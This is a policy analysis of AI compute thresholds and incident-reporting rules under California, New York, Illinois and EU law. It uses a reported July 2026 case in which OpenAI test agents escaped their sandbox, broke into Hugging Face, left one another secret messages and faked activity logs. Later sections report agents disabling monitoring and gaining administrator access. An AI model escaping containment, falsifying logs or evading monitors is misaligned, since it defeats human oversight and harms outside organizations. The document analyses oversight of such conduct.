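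Part of the error may have come from numerical precision. Chips such as the H100 perform 8-bit calculations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and Nesov now suspects that Anthropic used 16-bit arithmetic. SB 53 counts both kinds of operation equally. At the chip speed assumed earlier for SB 1047, a training run of 50 million chip-hours performs about 7.2 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or could perform about 1.4 × 10^26 in 8-bit. An outsider who knew how many chips a company used, and for how long, could therefore still be wrong about whether the act applied.

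Monitoring large data centers also becomes less useful if capable models need less compute. backslashN called the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another commenter thought secret AI projects would be easier than the planners of one such agreement had assumed. Nesov replied that much depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. About 5,000 H100 chips could complete a run of 2 × 10^25 operations in under four months, so a system designed to detect runs of 10^26 might miss it.

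Illinois and New York could improve on this. An Illinois auditor will have to establish which of a company's models are frontier models before checking whether the company followed the rules for them. New York's DIGIT office could probably require large developers to report the compute behind each model and explain how they counted it. Neither measure would help with a company that wrongly concluded that none of its models crossed the threshold, because it would not hire an auditor or register.

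### Why training compute has become a weaker guide to capability

The original case for compute thresholds assumed that a developer could not get the same capability with much less compute. At least four developments have weakened that assumption.

**Better algorithms.** Developers can improve a model's architecture, data and training methods to get the same result from fewer operations. McCandlish said much of the recent gain in capability came from such improvements, not just from more compute. In Nesov's hypothetical, Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and methods that became available later in 2026 are about three times as efficient, so Anthropic could now train an equally capable model with 10^26. One more modest improvement would bring it below the American threshold.

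A developer can pay for one large training run and then distill the resulting model into several smaller ones, each below the threshold but with much of the large model's ability.

SB 53 counts operations spent on reinforcement learning, but such an operation can have a very different effect from one spent on pre-training. One developer might spend 7.5 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 5 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning with programming problems. Another might split the same total, 8 × 10^25, equally between the two. Both models would have the same legal status, but the second may be much better at writing software that breaks into a network.

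The scaling laws behind the original case for compute thresholds do not settle this, because they relate compute to pre-training loss. On the day of McCandlish's disclosure, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own record of pre-training loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that this loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning, where models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

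**Computation spent when answering.** A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. Suppose a model with 200 billion active parameters makes 1,000 attempts at a task and writes 5,000 tokens each time. That takes about 2 × 10^18 operations, none of which count as training. Counting them wouldn't fix the threshold, because they amount to only one five-millionth of 10^25 operations, yet they could decide whether an attack succeeds.

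McCandlish expects AI systems to do more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs do not grow much. Capability would then outgrow training compute even faster.

McCandlish still described compute as an important foundation of AI development. If Nesov is right that the Mythos and Fable models were above 10^26 operations, Anthropic's most capable models also used the most compute. Compute may remain a reasonable way to rank models that one company trained at about the same time. The state laws, however, compare every model with a fixed number from 2023, which becomes a weaker indicator of capability as methods improve.

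### Testing the proposed repairs on two models

Legislators could lower the compute threshold, regulate companies based on their spending, test models' capabilities directly or revise the definitions regularly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists which companies the law should cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years.

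Two hypothetical developers illustrate how the options differ. The large company from the earlier example has $3 billion in AI revenue, spends $2 billion a year on AI research and development, and trained its model with 8 × 10^25 operations. A start-up has $50 million in revenue, spends $200 million a year, and used distillation to produce a model with 2 × 10^25 operations. The two models are equally good at breaking into networks.

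| Rule | Covers the large company's model? | Covers the start-up's model? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | No | No |
| More than 10^25 operations | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's proposal: more than 10^25 operations, plus a size test for the company | Yes | No |
| More than $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development | Yes | No |
| A test of hacking ability | Yes, once someone tests it | Yes, once someone tests it |

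#### A lower compute threshold

Anthropic called 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply new federal rules to models above that threshold if their developer earns more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

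The spending alternative closes a gap in the state laws. A lab with $100 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in research spending has too little revenue to be a large frontier developer in California, but Anthropic's proposal would include it. The proposal counts only AI-related revenue, however, so a supermarket chain's grocery sales would not make a small lab it owns qualify.

McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes its training is unusually efficient and more of its models would come under the rules. This is a point in the proposal's favor, though Anthropic can't see its competitors' figures and may be wrong about how its efficiency compares.

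Anthropic's proposal also says more than the state laws do about the duties that should follow. The policy framework, published that June (Anthropic, 2026), calls for developers to test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they have reduced those risks, publish the findings and answer to an agency that can act on them. Anthropic says it is more confident about some parts of the framework than others.

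In October, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that, according to a spokesperson, the draft represented the proposals in the June framework. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked in a post whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier and warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post.

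Sacks has a point about compute, since a run of 10^25 operations costs only about $14 million. But Anthropic's published proposal would exclude the start-up in the example, because its revenue and research spending are far too low. The objection is stronger for established companies. A software company with $600 million in AI-related revenue that spent $14 million training a customer service model would have the same status as the developer of a leading model. More companies will be in that position as AI revenue grows.

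Other critics thought the draft required too little. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges it much weaker than the bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and argues that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is today. According to Bot Mutiny, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would also override some state laws. A lower threshold covers more models, but the public gains little if officials can rarely act on what they learn about them.

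A lower threshold would also go out of date. Suppose training methods became three times as efficient every year. Training a model to match the large company's, which took 8 × 10^25 operations, would take about 2.7 × 10^25 after one year and 9 × 10^24 after two. At that rate, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would offset only about two years of progress.

#### A threshold based on AI spending

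In a 2025 paper on entity-based regulation, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating companies instead of individual models, and suggested a company's total spending on AI as a possible trigger. This includes spending on research, data, failed experiments and reinforcement learning, as well as the final training run. A company that finds a more efficient method will probably spend the savings on further research, so better algorithms would not quickly take it out of scope.

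For the large company in the example, a spending threshold of $1 billion a year would avoid most disputes about counting operations. Officials would not need to know whether its model took 8 × 10^25 operations or 1.1 × 10^26, and the rules could apply to all its models, including any it uses only internally. Its accountants and auditors already track most of the spending.

They would still need a rule for what counts as spending. Suppose another company buys $3 billion of chips, expects to use them for five years, and spends $300 million a year on salaries and data. If it spreads the cost of the chips evenly over the five years, it reports $900 million a year and is below the threshold. If it counts the whole purchase in the first year, it reports $3.3 billion for that year. A company that rents the same chips might report a third figure.

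Spending on AI can also have little to do with catastrophic risk. A carmaker might spend $1 billion a year on self-driving software without training a general-purpose model. Anthropic's proposal avoids this by combining the company's size with a compute threshold for the model, but that brings back the problem of counting compute.

Any spending threshold high enough to exempt small companies would also exempt the start-up. A legislator who mainly wants to supervise the companies most likely to create new dangerous capabilities may accept this. But the exemption is a serious gap if small companies can cheaply copy those capabilities.

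#### A test of capability

Of the repairs in the table, only a capability test covers the start-up because of what its model can do. It would also address McCandlish's view that regulators should consider a model's actual abilities and how quickly AI is speeding up AI research.

But it has the drawbacks that led legislators to choose compute. Experts disagree about tests and scores, and neither developer in the example would know before training whether the law applied. If developers ran the tests themselves, one that wanted to avoid being covered could lower its model's score by giving the model poor tools or too little time.

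Pre-training loss might offer an earlier signal, because a developer can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each lab adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until it could better understand and monitor its models. Kaplan welcomed the exchange of data but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. In the example, the start-up's model might have a mediocre loss but excellent hacking skills from reinforcement learning, and a limit based on loss alone would miss it.

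A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would have combined scale with capability. The text on file with the California Attorney General lists several measures of a company's scale, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending or AI revenue, more than 500 AI staff, and a training run above 10^26 operations. A new commission could adjust the compute figure.

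A company would also have to develop or control AI systems that met a capability requirement. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature, described a measure of this design in January and noted that the commission would define the capability threshold. The large company in the example meets the revenue and research spending criteria, so the commission could have covered its model regardless of training compute. The start-up would not have been covered if it met none of the criteria for scale, no matter how dangerous its model was.

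#### Regular revision

SB 53 already requires California's Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first recommendation is due four weeks after McCandlish's disclosure.

The act directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before they train or release a model, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is simple and can be applied in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. A spending threshold could meet all three criteria fairly well if the state defined spending carefully. A capability test would be hard to keep simple and hard to apply before training or release. These preferences may lead the department toward a lower compute figure or a measure of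 company size, even though a capability test comes closest to measuring the danger that the act addresses.

The department can only recommend changes to the compute threshold. SB 1047 would have let an agency reset the threshold by regulation. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, if the agency adopted no regulation by January 2027, the original definition would have remained in force until it did. Legislators removed a similar rulemaking power from SB 53 before it passed.

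Legislation takes longer. California bills usually take effect the following January unless they pass as urgent measures with a two-thirds vote (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If the department recommends a threshold of 10^25 operations on January 1, 2027 and legislators adopt it that year by an ordinary vote, it would apply from January 2028. By then, at the hypothetical rate of improvement used earlier, training a new model as capable as the large company's would take about 2.7 × 10^25 operations. The new threshold would cover new models of that capability for only about another year.

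ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues against copying this arrangement into federal law. California's legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year and can act on an annual recommendation. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by late October 2026, so a fixed federal definition could stay in force long after it stopped making sense. ARI would let federal agencies start a formal process for setting standards and hold companies to the results.

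Governor Newsom has separately proposed much broader changes. On September 18, 2026, he ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on independent verification, shutdown powers and incident reporting. The resulting recommendations, summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require them to undergo independent safety testing during training, development and deployment.

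Read literally, that would cover both developers in the example without any compute threshold, but it would also cover a two-person firm that adapts an open model to suggest recipes. Legislators would probably still need to define which companies must pay for independent testing. The test results could help them write a better definition by giving California evidence of what models at each level of compute can do.

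## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion under each law's reporting rule

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. During the test, AI agents running on those models left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. They accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets and applications, according to Xinhua. No deaths or injuries were reported.

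OpenAI announced its role in the intrusion on July 21. On August 26 it published a detailed report, and the evaluation group METR published an independent one. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, notes that METR's investigators examined only the period from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked or its response. Reporting deadlines usually run from the day a company learns of an incident, so the legal analysis depends partly on facts that METR did not investigate.

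Of the five laws, only SB 53 and the EU AI Act were in force that July. SB 1047 can be applied only hypothetically, as can the New York and Illinois laws, which take effect in January 2027. Under all five, the developer is the first to decide whether an event counts as an incident, and most of the evidence is in the developer's records.

| Law | Status in July 2026 | Deadline for the first report | Due date if OpenAI learned of its role on July 21 |
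|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days | August 5 |
| EU AI Act, under the Code of Practice | In force, but without fines until August 2 | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | July 26 |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | 72 hours | July 24 |
| New York RAISE Act | Not yet in force | 72 hours | July 24 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not yet in force | 72 hours | July 24 |

July 21 is the latest possible starting date for the deadlines, since OpenAI must have known of its role before announcing it. Even counting from then, every deadline would have passed at least three weeks before the August reports. A developer therefore has to classify an event before it fully understands what happened.

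### Whether SB 53 required a report

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a frontier developer to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The Hugging Face intrusion clearly falls outside three of them.

| Kind of incident | Facts of the Hugging Face event | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's parameters, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No reported death or injury | No |
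| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Far fewer than 50 people hurt, and no sign of $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury | No |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents falsified some records during a hacking test | Open to argument |

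Under the part of the definition in the third row, OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if somebody had been physically hurt, even though it lost control of hundreds of agents that were attacking another company. A theft of medical records or a week-long shutdown of a payroll system would not qualify either.

The fourth kind does not require anyone to be hurt, but it has several elements, and all of them must be present.

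At least one of the models must be a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI can check this from its own records.

**Deception to subvert controls or monitoring.** According to Mission Local's account of METR's report, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is deceptive and makes monitoring harder. OpenAI could argue that the agents were hiding their activity from the test's scoring system, not from the company, but OpenAI ran the scoring system.

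**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior.** This element is the hardest to interpret. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which goes further than the text. "This behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. According to the same article, the company had told the models to hack but not to break into another company's servers.

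Suppose a developer builds a test that a model can pass only by lying to its supervisor, and the model lies. The exception covers that lie because the developer wanted to see whether the model would tell it. If the developer is testing the model's programming skill and the model falsifies the logs to hide a shortcut, the exception should not apply. The Hugging Face event is closer to the second case. OpenAI's best reply is that it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and that getting around computer controls is part of what a hacking test is meant to elicit.

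The deception must demonstrate **materially increased catastrophic risk**, meaning a greater risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Hundreds of agents had attacked a real company without instructions to do so, and the act lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one route to catastrophe. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal commentary by Zhang Ying, points out that if a similar escape had reached a power grid, a hospital or air traffic control, the victims would have been members of the public with no security team and no way to identify the source.

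OpenAI could answer that the agents had a much more limited goal. Hugging Face, which stopped the agents itself, believes they were trying to get the answers to the test. Breaking into a company that hosts datasets also does not prove that the agents could cause $1 billion in damage. The act gives no baseline for "increased" and no method for estimating the risk, so a developer that wants to avoid reporting has the most room to argue here.

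California officials thought no report was due. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The first three kinds of incident support that conclusion, but the fourth is less clear than it suggests. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its findings about the logs. If OpenAI discovered the falsified logs only in August, and the other elements were present, the 15-day reporting period would have started then. The public record does not show whether the office reconsidered.

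The act also requires the office to accept incident reports from members of the public, so Hugging Face could have filed one. But the office must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. A victim also might not know that the attacker was an AI model, let alone whose model it was or how much compute went into it. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing.

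At the August hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Anthropic's Kyla Guru said the company had reviewed 141,000 of its test logs after the Hugging Face event. It found three cases where its models had entered real organizations' systems because somebody had connected a test environment to the internet by mistake. By her account, the models treated those systems as part of the exercise. If so, they were not deceiving Anthropic, so the fourth definition would not apply and SB 53 would not require a report, even though outsiders' systems were affected.

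The other case fits the definition better than the Hugging Face event. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this deceptively during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply. The remaining question would be whether their conduct demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, which OpenAI would again be the first to decide.

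### Unreleased models and internal use in California

At the same hearing, John Lindsay of OpenAI said that the models in the test included a research prototype for internal use only. SB 53's incident rule does not exempt such models. It applies to incidents "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, and the definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing and using a model as well as releasing it.

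The reporting duty has a gap for models still in training. A company can become a frontier developer as soon as training starts, but its model counts as a frontier model only if it "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a company plans a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, tests the model after 8 × 10^25, and finds that it has deceived staff to get around their monitoring. The company is already a frontier developer, but its model is arguably not yet a frontier model. SB 53 encourages reports about models below the threshold but does not require them. If the company found the same deception after 1.1 × 10^26 operations, the reporting duty could apply.

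The act also covers internal use through regular summaries that large frontier developers send to the state, but these are a poor substitute for incident reports. They summarize a company's assessments of catastrophic risk rather than events, and the act does not specify whether testing a model counts as "internal use". A company might conclude in June that its agents were unlikely to escape, lose control of them in July and send the state its June assessment in September. It would have to describe the escape only if a later assessment covered it. Because the summaries are confidential, outsiders could not point out the omission.

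A transparency report would not help either. A company must publish one only when it releases a model, so a prototype it never releases does not require one.

In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to seek changes to the act, which it had once opposed.

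OpenAI's proposed definition covers conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would improve on the current test because it requires no injury, deception or estimate of catastrophic risk, and a developer could apply it within days. The Hugging Face event would qualify if the agents could have reached confidential data, whether or not they took any.

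But the definition protects only third parties. The Attorney General of California alleges that in another attack, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. Under the proposed definition, OpenAI would not have to report that attack if the agents never threatened anyone else's data. Agents that control their developer's systems may be able to switch off the monitoring that would detect a later attack on outsiders. OpenAI separately proposed stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. These might reduce the risk, but the state would not be told if it happened anyway. A better definition would also cover serious breaches of the developer's own controls.

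### Why the event was reportable in the EU

The AI Act has a broader idea of harm. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

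The first two do not fit the event. The third might fit if the five datasets contained personal information about people in the EU, because EU data protection law protects a fundamental right. Whether the fourth fits would depend on what the intrusion cost Hugging Face. OpenAI would need information from Hugging Face to be sure about the third or fourth.

The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, covers the intrusion more directly. It treats a serious cybersecurity breach involving a provider's model, including a cyberattack, as a serious incident and allows five days for the first report. An attack by hundreds of agents on an outside company fits that description well. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report, so a provider can't wait for a full investigation. The provider still judges whether a breach is "serious". It could also argue that a voluntary code can't widen the Act's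 own definition, though that argument would be awkward for a signatory that has promised to report cyberattacks.

Reporting should also be a relatively small burden for a company. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a reporting template and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

In the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that the Hugging Face event was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes research models that are not yet on the market, so an identical attack could have different legal consequences depending on which model carried it out.

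KQED reports that OpenAI traced the intrusion to several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one it had not yet released. Huxiu's commentary treats the models as research prototypes OpenAI never meant to release, and considers it debatable whether the Act's duties applied to them. But if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI would have had to report that model's part in the attack, whatever the status of the unreleased model. Switching off GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards for a test would not make it a new model, because the Commission treats everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run as the same model.

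Future cases may lack that connection to a released product. Suppose a provider finishes a new pre-training run in March and plans to release the model in September. During a test in May, it loses control of the model, which attacks an outside company without any released model being involved. The provider could argue that in May it had no general-purpose model in the Act's sense and therefore no duty to report.

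| Model that attacks an outside company | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| One already on sale, with its safeguards removed for a test | Covered | Covered if above 10^26 |
| An unreleased version from the same pre-training run | Probably covered, under the Commission's definition of a model | Covered if above 10^26 |
| One from a new pre-training run, before release | Disputed | Covered once its training exceeds 10^26 |
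| A research prototype that the company will never release | The provider's strongest case for exclusion | Covered if above 10^26 |

In the table, "covered" means only that the law applies to the model. The event must also meet the law's definition of an incident before a report is required. California's SB 53 covers more unreleased models than a strict reading of the EU's law does, but its definition of an incident is much narrower, so it requires a report for far fewer of the things those models might do.

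The Commission could reply to the provider in the March example that a duty to report incidents would complement the Act's other duties before release. That reading fits the Act as a whole, but a court might not accept it, because all the duties depend on the definition that contains the exclusion. Designating the model as a systemic risk might not solve the problem, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models.

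Legislators could remove the doubt by applying the incident duty to any model above the compute threshold from the start of training. They could still exempt ordinary laboratory failures, such as a crash during a test, by requiring a report only when a model defeats the developer's own security or affects systems or people outside the developer's control.

### The three laws that were not in force

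According to the summary in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, SB 1047 would have required a developer to report every "artificial intelligence safety incident" affecting a covered model or a derivative the developer controlled. The incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm in one of several listed ways, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls.

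If the models were above the compute and cost thresholds, the event fits both descriptions. OpenAI's staff had asked the agents to hack, but not to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged that the models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet. Unlike SB 53, the bill did not require deception, and it had no exception for evaluations.

It is harder to say whether the event "demonstrably increases the risk" of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure, but the bill also covered damage on that scale from serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight.

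The phrase can be read in two ways. On a narrow reading, the event itself must make a catastrophe more likely, as the theft of a dangerous model would. OpenAI could then say that once Hugging Face had ended the intrusion, the danger was no greater than before. On a broad reading, the event only has to reveal a higher risk than people had recognized. The word "increases" favors the narrow reading, but the broad one is better suited to early warning. SB 53's fourth definition avoids some of this difficulty because its test is whether a model's deception "demonstrates" an increased risk.

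Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the event, given the "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He is probably right, because on the broad reading, a failure to contain hundreds of attacking agents is strong evidence of increased risk. But OpenAI would have first decided whether to report, within 72 hours and with little incentive to adopt that reading. The bill's yearly auditor might later have questioned a decision not to report.

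New York's RAISE Act uses the same four kinds of incident as SB 53, so here too three clearly do not apply and the fourth is arguable. A reasonable belief that an incident occurred is enough to start New York's 72-hour deadline, so a company could not wait to confirm every element. The faster deadline does not help if the company decides that the event is not an incident, though the state office that receives the reports could use its rulemaking power to ask for more information.

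Illinois also uses the term "critical safety incident" and a 72-hour deadline. If its officials interpret the term as California's did, OpenAI would not have had to report this event there either. From 2028, an Illinois auditor could at least check whether a company had followed its own safety framework's process for identifying incidents.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and California's lawsuit

Herbosch reports that OpenAI disclosed the event to the EU's AI Office, and Uuk notes that the Commission has since asked for more details. In the United States, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED. Neither account shows that OpenAI filed a formal incident report with California. A report under SB 53 would be exempt from the state's public records law, so the public would not necessarily know if OpenAI had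 filed one.

Most of what the public knows therefore comes from voluntary disclosure, which has been incomplete. According to the state's complaint, as Xinhua summarizes it, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. Some of the others may have been minor, but officials can't tell which without reports, and what a company tells investigators is a poor substitute for regular reporting.

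Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, complained at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The incident rule makes this hard to establish, because a lack of reports could mean either that there were no critical safety incidents or that developers decided none of their incidents qualified.

Attorney General Rob Bonta began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face event before he sued. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced an investigative subpoena and said his department was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly.

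On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law. The complaint's caption does not cite SB 53, but SB 53 could still become relevant because a breach of another statute can make a business practice unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law.

The state's allegations fit the older laws better than SB 53's incident rule, because under those laws Bonta does not have to prove a death, an injury or a $1 billion risk. He alleges that OpenAI used an environment with exploitable flaws to test models it knew were dangerous, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack. That claim, if a court accepts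 it, would help OpenAI on the timing of any report but would also support the state's allegation that the company was not monitoring its agents properly.

OpenAI disputes that it should be singled out. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. He also said that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the event. Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta support his point about other labs, but they do not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

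The state office that receives such reports had already said that the event did not qualify, which would have weakened a claim that OpenAI had illegally failed to report it. Bonta could have argued that the office was wrong about the fourth definition, or that it had spoken before the evidence about the logs came out. But OpenAI could have replied that it had read the law the same way the state did.

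## Attaching every duty to one line: the case for and against

OpenAI was the first to decide whether the Hugging Face intrusion was a reportable incident. Developers also make most of the other safety judgments under these laws.

| Question | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act with the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines a dangerous capability? | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Provider, for at least four listed risks |
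| Who sets the acceptable level of risk? | Legislature, as no "unreasonable risk" | Developer | Developer | Developer | Provider, with a justification |
| Who judges whether a model meets it? | Developer, then possibly a court | Developer | Developer | Developer | Provider, then possibly the AI Office |
| Who checks? | Yearly auditor; Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney general; DIGIT office | Yearly auditor from 2028; attorney general | AI Office; outside evaluators |
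| Can the state stop a risky release? | Yes, through a court order | No release ban to enforce | No release ban to enforce | No release ban to enforce | Yes, by restricting market access |
| Largest fine | 30% of the cost of training compute | $1 million per violation | $3 million per violation | $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |

The most important difference is whether anyone can overrule a developer that judges its own model safe. A court could have done so under SB 1047, and the AI Office can in the EU. The three state laws that passed give nobody that power. In those states, crossing the threshold mainly obliges a company to have a plan and follow it.

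### What a single line makes easier

With a single threshold, a company can check before training starts whether its planned compute and last year's revenue would put it over. It then has time to hire safety staff and write a framework before the model exists.

A high line also keeps small developers out. Brookings estimated that about five to eight companies fell under SB 53. There is a practical reason to spare smaller developers from writing a framework. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a study by a committee of the US National Academies, found that small pipeline operators disliked rules that required them to design their own safety programs. They said they lacked the skills in risk analysis and often preferred to be told exactly what to do, while large operators tended to want flexibility. A small lab above the compute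 line might likewise cope better with a short list of fixed tests than with a framework covering ten subjects, though the state laws require neither from it.

A single line also spares officials from having to rank models. Suppose one model is better at biology and another at hacking. Under graded duties, officials would have to decide which deserves stricter treatment, though experts can't yet measure either danger well. Under a single line, both developers have the same duties, and each works out what its own model needs.

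The duties can also change without a new statute. After the Hugging Face intrusion, a developer could have amended its framework to require stricter isolation of its test environments, and SB 53 would then have required it to comply. But a developer can weaken its framework just as easily, so this flexibility helps the public only if companies use it to strengthen their frameworks.

American chemical safety rules also attach a whole set of planning duties to a quantity. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) applies them to firms that handle more than a specified amount of certain dangerous chemicals. But the amount of a toxic gas on a site is a better guide to how many people a leak could hurt than training compute is to how much harm a model could do.

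### Two developers on either side of $500 million

Suppose company A had $490 million in revenue in 2027 and has trained a model using 5 × 10^26 operations. Company B had $510 million and has trained a model using 1.1 × 10^26. Both operate in all three states.

| In 2028 | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No | Yes |
| Registration in New York | No | Yes |
| Independent audit in Illinois | No | Yes |
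| Fine for failing to report an incident in California | None | Up to $1 million |

Company A has lighter duties than Company B, even though its model may well be more dangerous. Company B has the same duties as a company with a hundred times its revenue.

Whether B would try to stay below the line depends on how much crossing it costs. Suppose the full set of duties costs $10 million a year and B keeps 30 cents of each additional dollar of revenue as profit. The $10 million of revenue above the line added $3 million in profit, so B would have been $7 million better off stopping at $500 million. On these assumptions, B gains from crossing the line only if its revenue exceeds about $533 million.

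A fast-growing company would have little reason to keep its revenue below the line. If its revenue is about to rise from $400 million to $800 million, it will not turn away $300 million in sales to save $10 million. Delaying a sale would cost less. B could have signed a $15 million contract in January 2028 instead of December 2027, ended 2027 with $495 million and put off the full duties until at least January 2029, during which time it could release several models. Splitting in two would not help B in California or New York, where affiliates' revenue counts.

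Brookings reports that some observers worry companies may arrange their operations to stay under the revenue line. There is no public evidence that an AI company has done so, or has cut short a training run to stay under the compute line. Anthropic's models below the compute line are weak evidence of avoidance, since the company had been asking for a lower line. But secrecy about training compute would make avoidance hard to detect.

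Companies respond to sharp thresholds in other areas of law. In France, where several labor rules begin at 50 employees, economists have found unusually many firms with 49. A firm can stay at 49 employees for years without losing much, whereas an AI developer that stops growing may fall behind its rivals. Slow-growing companies near the threshold are therefore more likely to avoid it than the leading developers, whose revenue is far above it.

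Legislators could reduce the incentive to stay under the line by phasing the duties in. For example, they could require a short framework from $250 million in revenue, a full one from $500 million and an audit from $1 billion. A company would then save less by staying under any one line.

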